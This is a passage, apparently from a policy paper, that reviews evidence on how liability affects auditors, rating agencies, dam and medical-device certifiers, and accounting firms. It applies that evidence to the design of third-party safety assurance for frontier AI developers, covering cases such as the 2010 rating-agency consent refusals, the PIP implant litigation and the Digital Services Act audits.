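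Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, rated each state's law on whether outsiders could sue an auditor for negligence and on how courts divided damages among several defendants. Auditors were more likely to give a financially distressed company a warning if it was from a state where their liability was high.

They then used two changes in the law as a test: the California Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Bily* and the 1995 New Jersey statute that replaced auditors' wide duty to outsiders. After liability fell in those states, auditors gave significantly fewer warnings to companies there than to similar companies elsewhere. This result supports the New Jersey judges' prediction that liability would make audits more careful, at least in what auditors write, but it does not test the California judges' fear for young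 industries.

Two states are a small sample from which to draw a general rule. It is also unclear how the effect works, because shareholders sue auditors almost entirely under federal law, which neither change affected. The auditors may have been thinking of banks and other lenders, who can bring negligence claims under state law and lose money when a borrower fails.

A warning is worth giving as a defense only if it reduces the auditor's risk. Simple counts of lawsuits can make warnings appear to attract suits even when they prevent them, because auditors give most warnings to the clients that are most likely to end in court. Suppose that a warning halves the chance of a suit, from 20 to 10 percent for each of 100 risky clients and from 2 to 1 percent for each of 100 safe ones. If auditors warn 80 of the risky clients and 10 of the safe ones, suits follow 9 percent of the audits with warnings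 and only about 5 percent of those without.

Kaplan and Williams (2013), in *Do Going Concern Audit Reports Protect Auditors from Litigation?*, jointly estimated the effect of litigation risk on auditors' going-concern warnings and the effect of those warnings on litigation risk, using a sample of financially stressed companies. Auditors gave more warnings where they faced a higher risk of litigation, and the warnings made lawsuits less likely. When investors did sue, auditors who had given a warning were less likely to pay a large settlement. Kaplan told the W. P. Carey School of Business (2013), in *Breaking bad news may deter suits*, that he thought the law helped encourage auditors to alert investors. The study's weakness is that its estimates are right only if its equations separate the two effects.

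An increase in going-concern warnings does not always mean that the warnings have improved. *There's No Place Like Home* describes earlier research finding that auditors gave a warning before only about half of all bankruptcies. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* reports that of 2,921 American companies that received their first warning between 1999 and 2015, only 16.8 percent entered bankruptcy within a year. Substantial doubt does not mean that failure is likely within the year, so a company's survival does not prove its auditor wrong. Still, an auditor worried about lawsuits benefits from warning in doubtful cases, and much of the harm from unnecessary warnings falls on the companies.

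An AI assurance provider could protect itself in the same way, by signing a strong opinion with an exception for every test whose records were incomplete. Greater liability would then reduce the number of clean opinions but not the number of strong ones. Someone counting only clean opinions would wrongly conclude that firms had stopped signing.

### How carefully auditors work

Researchers cannot watch an audit, so they judge its quality from the company's accounts. Many use accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash, such as revenue from a sale on credit. Accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, so a lenient auditor can let managers use them to inflate profits.

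*Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) compares audits of companies just before they first sold shares to the public with later audits of the same companies. Auditors can be sued under Section 11 over the earlier accounts, but usually only for fraud over the later ones, and fraud is much harder to prove. Accruals in the earlier accounts were negative on average and lower than in the later ones, which suggests that auditors insisted on more cautious figures when their liability was greater.

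The companies are the same in both periods, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain the result. But a company that sells shares has new money to spend and may start selling more on credit, which raises accruals even if the audit doesn't change. Banks that underwrite the sale also check the accounts beforehand, and they may be responsible for some of the caution.

State law seems to have a similar influence. Gaver, Paterson and Pacini (2012), in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, studied 3,107 estimates by American property and casualty insurers of the money they would need to pay claims. The insurers were privately owned and each operated in a single state, which largely removed the influence of federal securities law. The findings supported the view that auditors demand more cautious estimates where outsiders can more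 easily sue them for negligence. However, the study compares states, and those with stricter auditor liability may also supervise insurers differently.

Lennox and Li's study of British audit firms is the main counterexample. After partners' personal wealth was protected, the firms were no more likely to give clean opinions, and their clients' accruals did not become significantly larger or less reliable. Clients did not leave or demand lower fees either.

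One possible explanation for this result is that partners don't need the threat of losing their homes to do good work, because they still have the firm's assets and their reputations to protect. Another is that two effects canceled out. Under unlimited liability, each partner has a reason to check the others' work, since anyone's mistake could ruin them all. In a limited liability partnership that reason is weaker, but partners have more to gain from taking care over their own audits, because only the negligent lose their personal wealth. A reform that also protected negligent partners would still weaken their reason to check each other's work, but it wouldn't give them this added reason to take care over their own.

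Firth, Mo and Wong (2012), as described by Lennox and Li, compared Chinese audits from 2000 to 2004 by partnerships with unlimited liability and by limited liability companies, whose owners were protected even if they had been negligent. The partnerships were more likely to issue modified opinions, which depart from the standard clean report. This suggests that full protection from personal liability makes auditors more lenient. But the study compares different firms instead of following the same firms through a change, and more cautious auditors may have been more willing to work in partnerships. Lennox and Li add that other safeguards on audit quality were relatively weak in China, so liability may have mattered more there.

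Liability protection did no measurable harm to audits in Britain, where negligent signers lost it, but was associated with more lenient reports in China, where it covered negligent signers too. A safe harbor for AI safety opinions could follow the British rule by protecting only firms that had taken due care.

The audited company can also prevent errors. Temple University's Fox School of Business (2025) describes a study of a rule that limits when an auditor sued by outsiders can blame its client's negligence. Some American states have adopted the rule and others have rejected it, which shifts liability from the auditor to the company. Between 2000 and 2015, companies corrected their published accounts less often after their state rejected the rule, perhaps because they took more care once they had more to lose. Corrections are an imperfect measure of errors, because companies don't correct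 errors that nobody finds. If the result is right, though, reducing an AI auditor's liability need not make the public less safe, provided that the developer takes on the liability the auditor sheds.

### Compulsory audits at a fixed level

American law requires listed companies to have their annual accounts audited, and an audit gives reasonable assurance. An auditor that fears a lawsuit can turn the client down, raise its fee, add a warning or do more work, but it cannot replace the audit with a limited assurance report. These studies therefore seldom cover the choice that matters most for AI, which is whether to give reasonable or limited assurance. They could not have detected a shift to weaker opinions even if every auditor would have preferred to give them.

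The legal requirement also reduces the effect of refusals. A listed company whose auditor resigns must find another, and it can usually do so by paying more or hiring a smaller firm, so an opinion still appears. An AI developer that has only pledged to hire an auditor could respond to a refusal by accepting a weaker report or publishing none. The same fear of lawsuits could therefore do more damage in a voluntary market than it has done to financial audits. Studying that possibility requires data from markets where the signer and its client can choose the level of assurance.

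## Cases in which certifiers were sued, refused to sign or withdrew

A certifier that fears liability can decline to sign, and studies of compulsory audits are poorly suited to measuring how often that happens. Some certifiers have refused publicly, and others have signed and then faced years of litigation. These cases show how liability can stop a firm from signing, but they are not a fair sample, so they can't show how often it does. Journalists and prosecutors take an interest in a certifier after a disaster or an open refusal, while nobody writes about auditors who consent to being named in a share offering and hear nothing more about it. Firms that quietly decide not to bid for a job also leave no record.

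### Credit ratings, July 2010

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings matter especially for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, such as car loans. From 1982, the SEC's Rule 436(g) let issuers print the leading American agencies' ratings in their registration statements without the agencies' consent. Under the rule, buyers could not sue those agencies as experts under Section 11 for careless ratings, as they could sue auditors for careless audits.

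The SEC asked for views on ending the exemption in October 2009, after highly rated mortgage securities had collapsed. *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011), by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, reports that five of the eleven published replies came from employees or consultants of the four largest agencies, and that all five opposed the change. Moody's chief operating officer predicted that agencies would rate fewer borrowers, especially small ones. Two lawyers advising Moody's wrote that agencies might be unable to prepare ratings if they had to prove in court that they had taken due care.

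Congress ended the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, effective 22 July 2010. At about that time, Moody's, Standard & Poor's, DBRS and Fitch announced that they would not consent to the use of their ratings. SEC rules required the prospectus for an asset-backed security to disclose the rating if the sale depended on one, but issuers could not print it without the agency's consent. Public offerings of these securities stopped on 22 July. Ford's finance company had to postpone a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans, according to *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* in the trade publication Asset Securitization Report.

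SEC staff almost immediately sent Ford Credit a no-action letter saying they would not recommend enforcement against issuers that left the ratings out, and Ford went ahead with its sale. The relief was supposed to last six months. In November the agencies were still refusing and registered offerings could not continue without the relief, so the staff extended it "pending further notice." Fifteen years later, the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA (2025), told the SEC that no registered deal had named a rating agency since the exemption ended.

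This is the cleanest test of the claim that liability deters signers. The agencies had the same staff, methods and data on 22 July as on the day before, and they had already rated Ford's bonds. Their liability changed on a date that Congress had chosen, and all four refused to let an issuer print their ratings. Missing criteria or insufficient evidence cannot explain the refusal, because the ratings already existed.

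Something similar had happened in Australia, where the regulator, ASIC, withdrew a rule that had let issuers cite credit ratings without the agencies' consent. Under Australian law, only agencies that consented could be liable. *Public bonds no longer rated by agencies*, an article in Banking Day, reported that the agencies had abandoned the country's retail market. New licensing requirements arrived at about the same time, so liability may not have been the only reason.

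The American agencies gave up very little by refusing consent to print their ratings, because they went on selling them. Fitch even published a report on the Ford deal while refusing to be named in the prospectus. The agencies also did not switch to a weaker opinion. An AI assurance provider that turned down a whole engagement would lose its fee, so it may be less willing to refuse than the agencies were.

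The episode also did not show whether the agencies would have agreed for a higher fee. The Massachusetts Attorney General, Martha Coakley, complained that the SEC staff gave way before the market could price the new liability. "Calculating risk of loss is the business of the rating agencies," her office wrote. If an agency had put the chance of paying the full $1.08 billion, the maximum under Section 11, at one in a thousand, its expected payout would have been $1.08 million, or 0.1 percent of what Ford was raising. Ford might well have paid that to save the sale. The agencies had little reason to name a price, because they had threatened months earlier to refuse and could expect the regulator to give way.

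Auditors consent to the same liability every time a company with audited accounts registers a share offering. One reason they accept it when rating agencies did not may be that an audit opinion concerns past accounts and follows detailed standards, which help an auditor prove that it was diligent, whereas a rating is a forecast. Another is that issuers need audited accounts and have to pay whatever the auditor's signature costs. Once the SEC let issuers omit the ratings, they had no reason to pay for the agencies' consent. Cross (2010), the SEC official who announced the relief, noted in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that ordinary corporate bonds had not been meaningfully affected, because different rules applied to them.

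The House Financial Services Committee voted 31 to 19 in 2011 to restore the exemption. Its report on the bill, *Asset-Backed Market Stabilization Act of 2011*, warned that liability might drive out smaller agencies, which would find it harder to bear the risk. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that restoring the exemption would cost investors nothing, since the agencies were keeping their ratings out of the documents, so nobody had grounds to sue them. The bill did not become law. In Americans for Financial Reform's 2022 *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit No-Action Letter*, a group of campaigners and academics asked the SEC to withdraw the Ford letter. Congress had meant to make the agencies liable for careless ratings, but their refusal and the SEC's response left investors without that protection.

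The Dodd-Frank Act also made it easier to sue rating agencies for fraud and to penalize them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act. The odds of a rating below investment grade rose by a factor of 1.19, and the odds of a false warning, meaning a low rating for a bond that did not default within a year, rose by a factor of 1.84. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. A company's share price fell by an average of 1.2 percent after a downgrade, compared with 2.5 percent before the act.

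Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies rated too harshly to protect their reputations. Their study measures the effect of the Act as a whole and has no comparison group of agencies that the Act didn't affect, so the aftermath of the financial crisis could explain part of the change. If they are right, agencies avoided one kind of liability by refusing consent and the others by giving more pessimistic opinions, much as auditors have done with going-concern warnings.

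### Brazilian mine dams

Mining companies store wet waste, called tailings, behind large dams. In Brazil the owner of such a dam must regularly send the mining regulator an engineer's signed declaration that the dam is stable. In September 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, signed one for a dam at Vale's iron ore mine near Brumadinho. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed about 270 people.

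The engineers also had reasons to sign. Vale was paying their employer and needed a declaration for the regulator, even though the dam no longer received waste. According to *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), the engineers could have refused but instead adopted a new and faulty calculation method that let them declare the dam safe. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It told Insurance Journal that it believed its subsidiary and Vale had followed the laws and standards of the time (*TÜV SÜD Hit by 'Significant Damages' Claim in Germany Over 2019 Brazil Dam Tragedy*, 2021).

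If the engineers did know that the dam was unsafe, the prospect of liability did not stop them from signing. The chance of a collapse in any one year may have seemed small, but the loss of the client's business would have been immediate. An AI assurance provider that depends on a few large developers could face the same temptation to sign.

Police arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers within days of the collapse. State prosecutors in Minas Gerais charged 16 people and two companies, Vale and TÜV SÜD, in early 2020, but the courts argued until December 2022 over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR, 2026) reports that hearings began in February 2026 and are currently scheduled to run until May 2027. Prosecutors in Munich are investigating separately and expect to finish by the end of 2026 or early 2027, nearly eight years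 after the disaster.

The civil case against TÜV SÜD has also been slow. The municipality of Brumadinho and relatives of one victim sued in Munich in October 2019 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *TÜV SÜD lawsuit in Germany*), and the court held its first hearing in September 2021. The claimants' law firm, Pogust Goodhead (2026), said in *Brumadinho case moves forward* that more than 1,400 claimants were seeking R$3.2 billion (roughly $600 million). The court heard the case for three more days in May 2026.

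The claimants are suing TÜV SÜD, the German parent company, although its Brazilian subsidiary signed the declaration. If they win, a large firm that signs AI safety opinions through a thinly capitalized subsidiary will seem less protected from liability, at least where the parent is involved in the subsidiary's work. Even if TÜV SÜD wins, it will have spent more than seven years defending itself, and a cap on damages would not have prevented the criminal investigations.

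After the collapse, many engineers stopped signing. In April 2019 Brazil's National Mining Agency barred 56 dams from receiving more waste because they lacked a valid stability declaration, which a little over 400 dams needed. In 39 of these cases the engineers had not confirmed that the dam was stable, and in the other 17 the owner had not sent a declaration. At most 39 of the cases were refusals, and possibly fewer, because an owner's own staff can also conclude that a dam is unstable.

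Some of these dams were probably dangerous. About 500 people had to leave their homes below Vale's Sul Superior dam in February 2019 after engineering consultants refused to confirm that it was stable. Engineers had learned from Brumadinho that a dam of this type could liquefy and collapse with almost no warning. An engineer who believed a similar dam was safe in September 2018 could have changed their mind by March 2019 without thinking about lawsuits. The regulator also tightened its requirements, so a dam could fail the new test without having become weaker.

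Fear of punishment must also have played some part. Most of the dams had changed little in six months, but engineers had seen two colleagues go to jail and now had a strong personal reason not to sign when a result was borderline. The evidence of danger and the threat of prosecution grew at the same time, so the number of missing declarations, unlike the rating agencies' refusal, cannot be used to separate their effects. Most of these dams have not collapsed since, but this does not show that they were safe, because owners have drained, reinforced or dismantled many of them and moved people out of the way.

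An engineer's refusal to sign for a dam harms the mine owner and its workers if the dam is safe, but it may save the lives of people living below if the dam is dangerous. The same would be true in AI. If an assurance provider declined to sign an opinion on a developer's safeguards, outsiders could not tell from the refusal alone whether the provider feared a lawsuit or had found a problem. A liability cap that persuaded it to sign would be useful if it feared a lawsuit, but dangerous if it had found a problem. A public statement of the provider's reasons would help outsiders tell which was the case, provided that the developer could not sue over it.

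### Breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, sold silicone breast implants to about 300,000 women around the world. It had secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone, which cost a seventh as much as the medical kind. The fraud came to light in 2010 after doctors noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

European law required PIP to have its quality system approved by a "notified body", a private firm that a government has authorized to check medical devices. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company unrelated to TÜV SÜD. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It examined PIP's procedures and documents, but did not test the implants or compare PIP's silicone purchases with its production.

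Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what European law required of a notified body. The judges replied in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but that once they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The judges left each country's law to decide when patients could claim damages. The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found nothing that gave TÜV Rheinland reason for suspicion.

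French courts repeatedly disagreed about the same audits. In November 2013 a court in Toulon found that TÜV Rheinland had neglected its duties and ordered it to compensate distributors and hundreds of women, as Jeanneaud (2013) reported in *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal*. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015 and held that the company had met its obligations, according to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015). By then the women had been paid their compensation, and about 1,700 of them faced having to repay it. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the 2015 ruling in 2018 and ordered a retrial, as the Jersey Evening Post reported.

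In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges' main reason was that a careful auditor should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorized supplier to fill all the implants it was making.

The Paris appeal court ruled on another group of claims three months later. Euronews' *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021) reported that the judges had found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The company's announcement, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), emphasized that the court had cleared it of liability to many of the plaintiffs. Both can be true, since a court can uphold some claims and dismiss others. The Court of Cassation considered the conflicting appeal judgments in four decisions in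 May 2023, almost ten years after the Toulon ruling.

TÜV Rheinland could not have predicted its liability when it approved PIP's quality system. The European judges agreed that the rules did not normally require it to do more, but French judges held it responsible for missing a fraud that comparing two numbers would have exposed. The law firm CMS warned in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that notified bodies may not be able to blame a manufacturer's fraud if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it, and that they may owe damages to distributors as well as patients. The distributors lost only money, and many American courts would not have let them sue an auditor for that.

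Suppose an AI developer claims to have run a safety test on every version of a model, but its records show it paid for too little computing time to do so. An assurance provider that looked only at the test reports would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland. Saying that its opinion covered only procedures might not protect the provider from liability if the records were easy to check.

Despite the lawsuits, TÜV Rheinland still certifies medical devices. The February 2021 award was at least €39 million, a manageable sum for a company with annual revenue of about €2 billion, and insurance may have covered some of it. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from more than 80 around the time of the scandal to fewer than 60 by 2017. But European authorities were also inspecting notified bodies much more strictly in those years, and a new regulation then made them all reapply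 for authorization. Only about twenty had been authorized when the regulation took effect in May 2021, and about fifty by 2025.

Manufacturers faced long waits for certificates, and the European Union eventually extended its deadlines. Stricter authorization explains the shortage of notified bodies better than liability does, because their number recovered as authorities approved more applications, even though the French litigation continued. Some firms may still have decided not to apply because of the PIP rulings, but nobody has counted them. The experience suggests that strict accreditation requirements for AI could leave too few assurance providers even if the law protected them from lawsuits.

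### Accounting firms

In August 1992 the six largest American accounting firms published a joint statement, *The Liability Crisis in the United States*. They wrote that they had spent $477 million on lawsuits in 1991, or 9 percent of their American accounting and auditing revenue. They put total claims against the profession at about $30 billion and said that liability was driving auditors away from risky clients and industries.

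The firms' own averages make the $30 billion look less alarming. In 1991 the average claim against them was for $85 million, but the average settlement was $2.7 million, about 3 percent of that. Defending the average claim cost them $3.5 million, more than settling it. A $50 million cap would therefore have reduced the largest claims but not a typical settlement. A rule that let judges dismiss weak claims early could have saved much of the legal cost.

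The six firms selected and published these figures as part of a campaign to change the law. All of them continued to audit listed companies, so the crisis they described had not stopped them from signing strong opinions. They may have turned away individual clients, as they said, but readers could not tell from their statement how many of those clients had gone without an audit. The 1995 Act gave the profession some of what it wanted, and the firms later sought caps on damages.

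The accounting firm Laventhol & Horwath had more than 100 lawsuits outstanding when it filed for bankruptcy in November 1990. Its chief executive blamed the cost of winning lawsuits more than the cost of losing them. Lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since a weakening economy and heavy bank debts had also hurt the firm. Because Laventhol was an ordinary partnership, its partners were personally liable for its debts, and current and former partners eventually agreed to contribute about $48 million.

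Laventhol's collapse gives the owners of a small assurance firm good reason to fear losing the firm, even if they expect to win in court and limited liability protects their savings. An AI assurance firm with $20 million in assets could afford to defend only about five lawsuits at the 1991 average cost of $3.5 million each, not adjusted for inflation, even if it paid no damages.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest firms by 2002, collapsed for a different reason. It had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, and its staff had shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. The Justice Department announced its indictment for obstruction of justice in March 2002. Hundreds of Andersen's roughly 2,300 listed clients left within months, since a firm convicted of a felony could not audit listed companies. A jury convicted it in June,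 and it stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

Enron's investors recovered a little over $110 million from Andersen's businesses, about 1 percent of Andersen's $9.3 billion worldwide revenue in its last full year. Without the indictment, Andersen might have had to pay much more. In early 2002 it had reportedly discussed a settlement of up to $750 million, and other investors were suing over other failed clients. Andersen had lost most of its business before any court ordered it to pay Enron's shareholders, so a cap on damages would not have kept its clients from leaving.

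Prosecutors seem to have learned from the Andersen case. In 2005 they accused KPMG, another large accounting firm, of selling illegal tax shelters, but agreed not to take it to trial if it paid $456 million and accepted outside supervision. KPMG paid about four times as much as Enron's investors had recovered from Andersen and kept most of its audit clients.

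## Which level of assurance firms sign when a new law demands it

Several laws have required companies to have an outside firm examine something that such firms had rarely given an opinion on. Some required reasonable assurance immediately, while others began with limited assurance.

### Internal controls at American companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Section 404 requires the managers of listed companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. One example is a rule that the employee who approves a payment cannot also record it. Section 404(b) requires each larger company's auditor to give its own opinion on those controls. This requirement first applied to fiscal years that ended on or after 15 November 2004.

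The auditor had to give reasonable assurance and could not choose a lower level. If it found even one material weakness, a flaw in the controls serious enough to let a material error into the accounts, it had to give an adverse opinion, stating that the controls were not effective. The criteria were already familiar because most companies used a framework published in 1992 by COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations. Congress gave auditors no protection from lawsuits over the new opinions. An auditor whose control opinion became part of a registration statement faced Section 11 liability for it, as it did for its opinion on the accounts.

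The firms signed the opinions even though investors were suing auditors more often in those years than at any time since. Audit Analytics (2007) reported that 15.9 percent of opinions were adverse in the first year and 9.6 percent in the second. The rate reached a low of 3.4 percent in 2010 and was 5.3 percent in 2015, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*. Part of the early decline came from companies repairing their controls. The opinion describes the controls at the end of the year, so a company that finds a weakness in March and fixes it by December can still get a clean opinion.

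Auditors also charged much more. Raghunandan and Rama (2006) found that average audit fees at 660 manufacturing companies were 86 percent higher in 2004 than in 2003, and that companies with a material weakness paid 43 percent more than the rest. *Internal Control Quality and Audit Pricing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* found that fees varied with the severity of a company's problems. The increase is smaller today. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that a company's audit fee rises by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year it loses the exemption for smaller companies.

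This is strong evidence against the claim that firms will not sign a new kind of strong opinion until the law limits their liability. But the act made the control opinion part of the same engagement as the rest of the audit work, so an auditor that refused to sign it would have lost the client. The opinion also added only modest liability, because investors who lost money on false accounts could already sue the auditor. A firm considering its first opinion on an AI developer has no existing audit of the developer's safety to lose by refusing.

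The legal requirement also did not guarantee that the opinions were right. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* describes regulators' concern in 2009 that auditors were systematically failing to find and report material weaknesses. It suggests this may be partly because auditors who issue adverse opinions are more likely to be dismissed. *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*, from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, later noted that adverse opinions were rising, but so were clean control opinions at companies that then announced corrections to their accounts.

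### Online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for online services on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Some duties are simple, such as publishing a contact address. Others are as open-ended as anything in a frontier AI framework, such as the duty in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that a platform's service creates for public health, elections and fundamental rights.

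The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. For every duty, the auditor must conclude with reasonable assurance that the platform complied ("positive"), complied but could improve ("positive with comments") or did not comply ("negative"). An auditor that cannot reach that level of assurance must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor bases its criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. The regulation neither caps the auditor's liability nor creates a safe harbor.

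The Commission consulted on a draft in 2023. Mazars (2023), an international accounting firm, recommended limited assurance for the first audits and reasonable assurance from the second year, once platforms and auditors had a common understanding of the criteria. It wanted the Commission or an independent body, not auditors, to set those criteria. It did not mention liability in its response. CCIA Europe (2023), which represents technology companies, suggested restricting the early audits to duties that can be checked with a yes or no. Holistic AI's *Digital Services Act* counted more than 40 comments on the draft, mostly about the level of assurance, standards and benchmarks.

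Mazars's answer fits the view that missing criteria deter firms more than lawsuits do. But a firm may find it easier to complain publicly about criteria than to admit it fears being sued. The Commission kept reasonable assurance, as Deloitte told its clients when the final rules came out.

In 2024, all 19 services that had to be audited under the Digital Services Act published audit reports, and EY, Deloitte or KPMG wrote 17 of them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round, in which 23 services published reports. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments. The auditor gave no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram. Temu and the pornography site XNXX.com also had to be audited but had not published a report by December 2025.

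Most of the individual conclusions were favorable. In the second round, 79 percent were positive, 15 percent were positive with comments and 6 percent were negative. The overall results look much worse because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 75 duties and a 98 percent chance of passing each one, independently of the others, would have a 22 percent chance of passing them all. Google (2025) complained in its response to the audits that it had complied with 94 percent of the audited obligations, yet each of its services received a negative opinion.

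#### What three auditors signed in 2025

In the report that online fashion retailer Zalando published in 2025, Deloitte concluded that the company had complied with 71 requirements and partly failed four. Another 19 had not come up during the year, so Deloitte gave no conclusion on them. Deloitte stated that Zalando had complied in all material respects except for the four partial failures, but called its opinion negative because the regulation required it to.

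EY's opinion in the report that Google (2025) published on its app store, Google Play, was also negative and had the same "except for" form. EY listed the definitions Google had supplied and said that Google was responsible for interpreting the law. It also said that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems".

BDO examined the social network X and gave positive conclusions, some with comments, on 51 requirements (X, 2025). Another 14 requirements covered situations that had not arisen. BDO refused to conclude on the remaining 10 because the Commission was investigating whether X had broken them. It called its overall opinion negative for that reason and said it would otherwise have been positive with comments.

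All three auditors restricted the use of their reports to the company and the regulators, although the law requires the company to publish them. BDO added that it accepted no responsibility to anyone but X. This wording makes it harder for an outsider who lost money to sue, but it would be a weaker defense against someone who was physically injured.

The contracts attached to two of the reports set out the auditors' liability. Google cannot recover more from EY than the fees it paid for the relevant services in the previous twelve months, except where EY committed fraud or willful misconduct or where the law forbids the limit. Google must also cover EY's costs and damages if outsiders sue after Google discloses the report to them. The contract allows EY and Google to leave out duties that fall outside EY's experience.

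Deloitte expected to charge Zalando €235,000 for its work. Its standard terms capped its liability at €4 million. Zalando asked for a €10 million cap, and Deloitte agreed for an extra €10,819. At that price, Deloitte would break even if claims used up the whole extra €6 million once in about 550 such audits. The new cap was about 43 times the expected fee, far more generous to the client than EY's terms. It also applied to claims by certain outsiders whom German law lets sue under someone else's contract.

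This contract is rare evidence of what an auditor charges to accept more liability on a new subject. The price was small, but this is a single contract with a clothes retailer, where few people could have had a large claim. The contract adopts standard German terms that exclude death and injury from the liability cap, so the same clause would not limit what an AI assurance provider owed to injured people.

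#### Refusals to conclude

BDO's ten refusals to give a conclusion followed a practice that began in the first round of audits. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six provisions for TikTok, because the Commission had open investigations. The auditors said the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis in the act for withholding conclusions for this reason, and notes that EY had acknowledged Facebook's full cooperation.

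In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) traces the practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms. He thinks the unstated reason is liability, because the Commission could later contradict a clear opinion and expose the auditor to legal or professional challenge.

The pattern gives his view some support. Articles 34 and 35 are equally vague for every platform, yet auditors concluded on them for most platforms that were not under investigation, so vague criteria alone did not stop them from signing. They declined to conclude when an authority was about to publish its own conclusion. However, the auditors' stated concern about missing evidence would also explain the pattern.

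The consulting firm FTI, which audited X in the first round, is the exception. It gave negative conclusions on parts of Articles 34 and 35 even though X was already under investigation, so an auditor evidently could find enough evidence to reach one. But a negative conclusion is safer during an investigation, because any more damaging evidence the Commission holds would confirm it and would contradict a positive one. FTI's report therefore does not prove that auditors could have given positive conclusions with the same confidence.

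X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the next audit. Of the original 19 platforms, only AliExpress also changed auditors. Albert suspects that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinion. If he is right, FTI lost a client for giving an unwelcome opinion. American auditors face the same risk when they criticize a company's controls.

A cap on damages would probably not have changed the refusals. EY's contract with Google already limits what the client can recover to a year's fees. If its contract with Facebook's owner was similar, EY risked little from a lawsuit by its client and more from being publicly contradicted or professionally disciplined. An AI auditor might likewise stop giving conclusions as soon as a regulator opened an investigation, when the public most wanted them.

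#### Strong assurance on narrow claims

Auditors also limited what their strong opinions meant. Holznagel reports that EY, in auditing Facebook, copied the text of the law as its criteria and added management's own definitions where management had them. He found no instance of EY telling Facebook that a definition was inadequate. On systemic risk, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a procedure for assessing it, without judging the danger themselves. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' audits on one duty, the labelling of influencers' paid posts. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different rigor, but found all eight platforms compliant.

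An auditor of a frontier AI developer could do the same. Suppose the developer promises "appropriate testing" in its framework and defines this as any test its own staff approve. An auditor could check the approvals and honestly give reasonable assurance that the developer kept its promise. The opinion would be strong in form and a court would be unlikely to find it false, but the public would learn almost nothing from it about whether the tests were adequate.

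### Sustainability reports

Sustainability reporting laws make companies disclose information such as their greenhouse gas emissions and the risks climate change poses to their business. Most lawmakers who wanted assurance on these reports started with limited assurance.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required limited assurance at first. The Commission was to decide by October 2028 whether reasonable assurance was feasible and, if so, adopt standards for it. In February 2026 the EU adopted a simplification law that removed this step, mainly to spare companies the cost, so limited assurance is now the permanent requirement. The directive gave signers no special protection from liability, which depends on each country's law.

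California's SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. These reports need limited assurance from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030, though the state's Air Resources Board did not require assurance for the first reports, due in August 2026. The law shields companies from penalties for some honest mistakes about their suppliers' and customers' emissions, but it gives assurance providers no similar protection.

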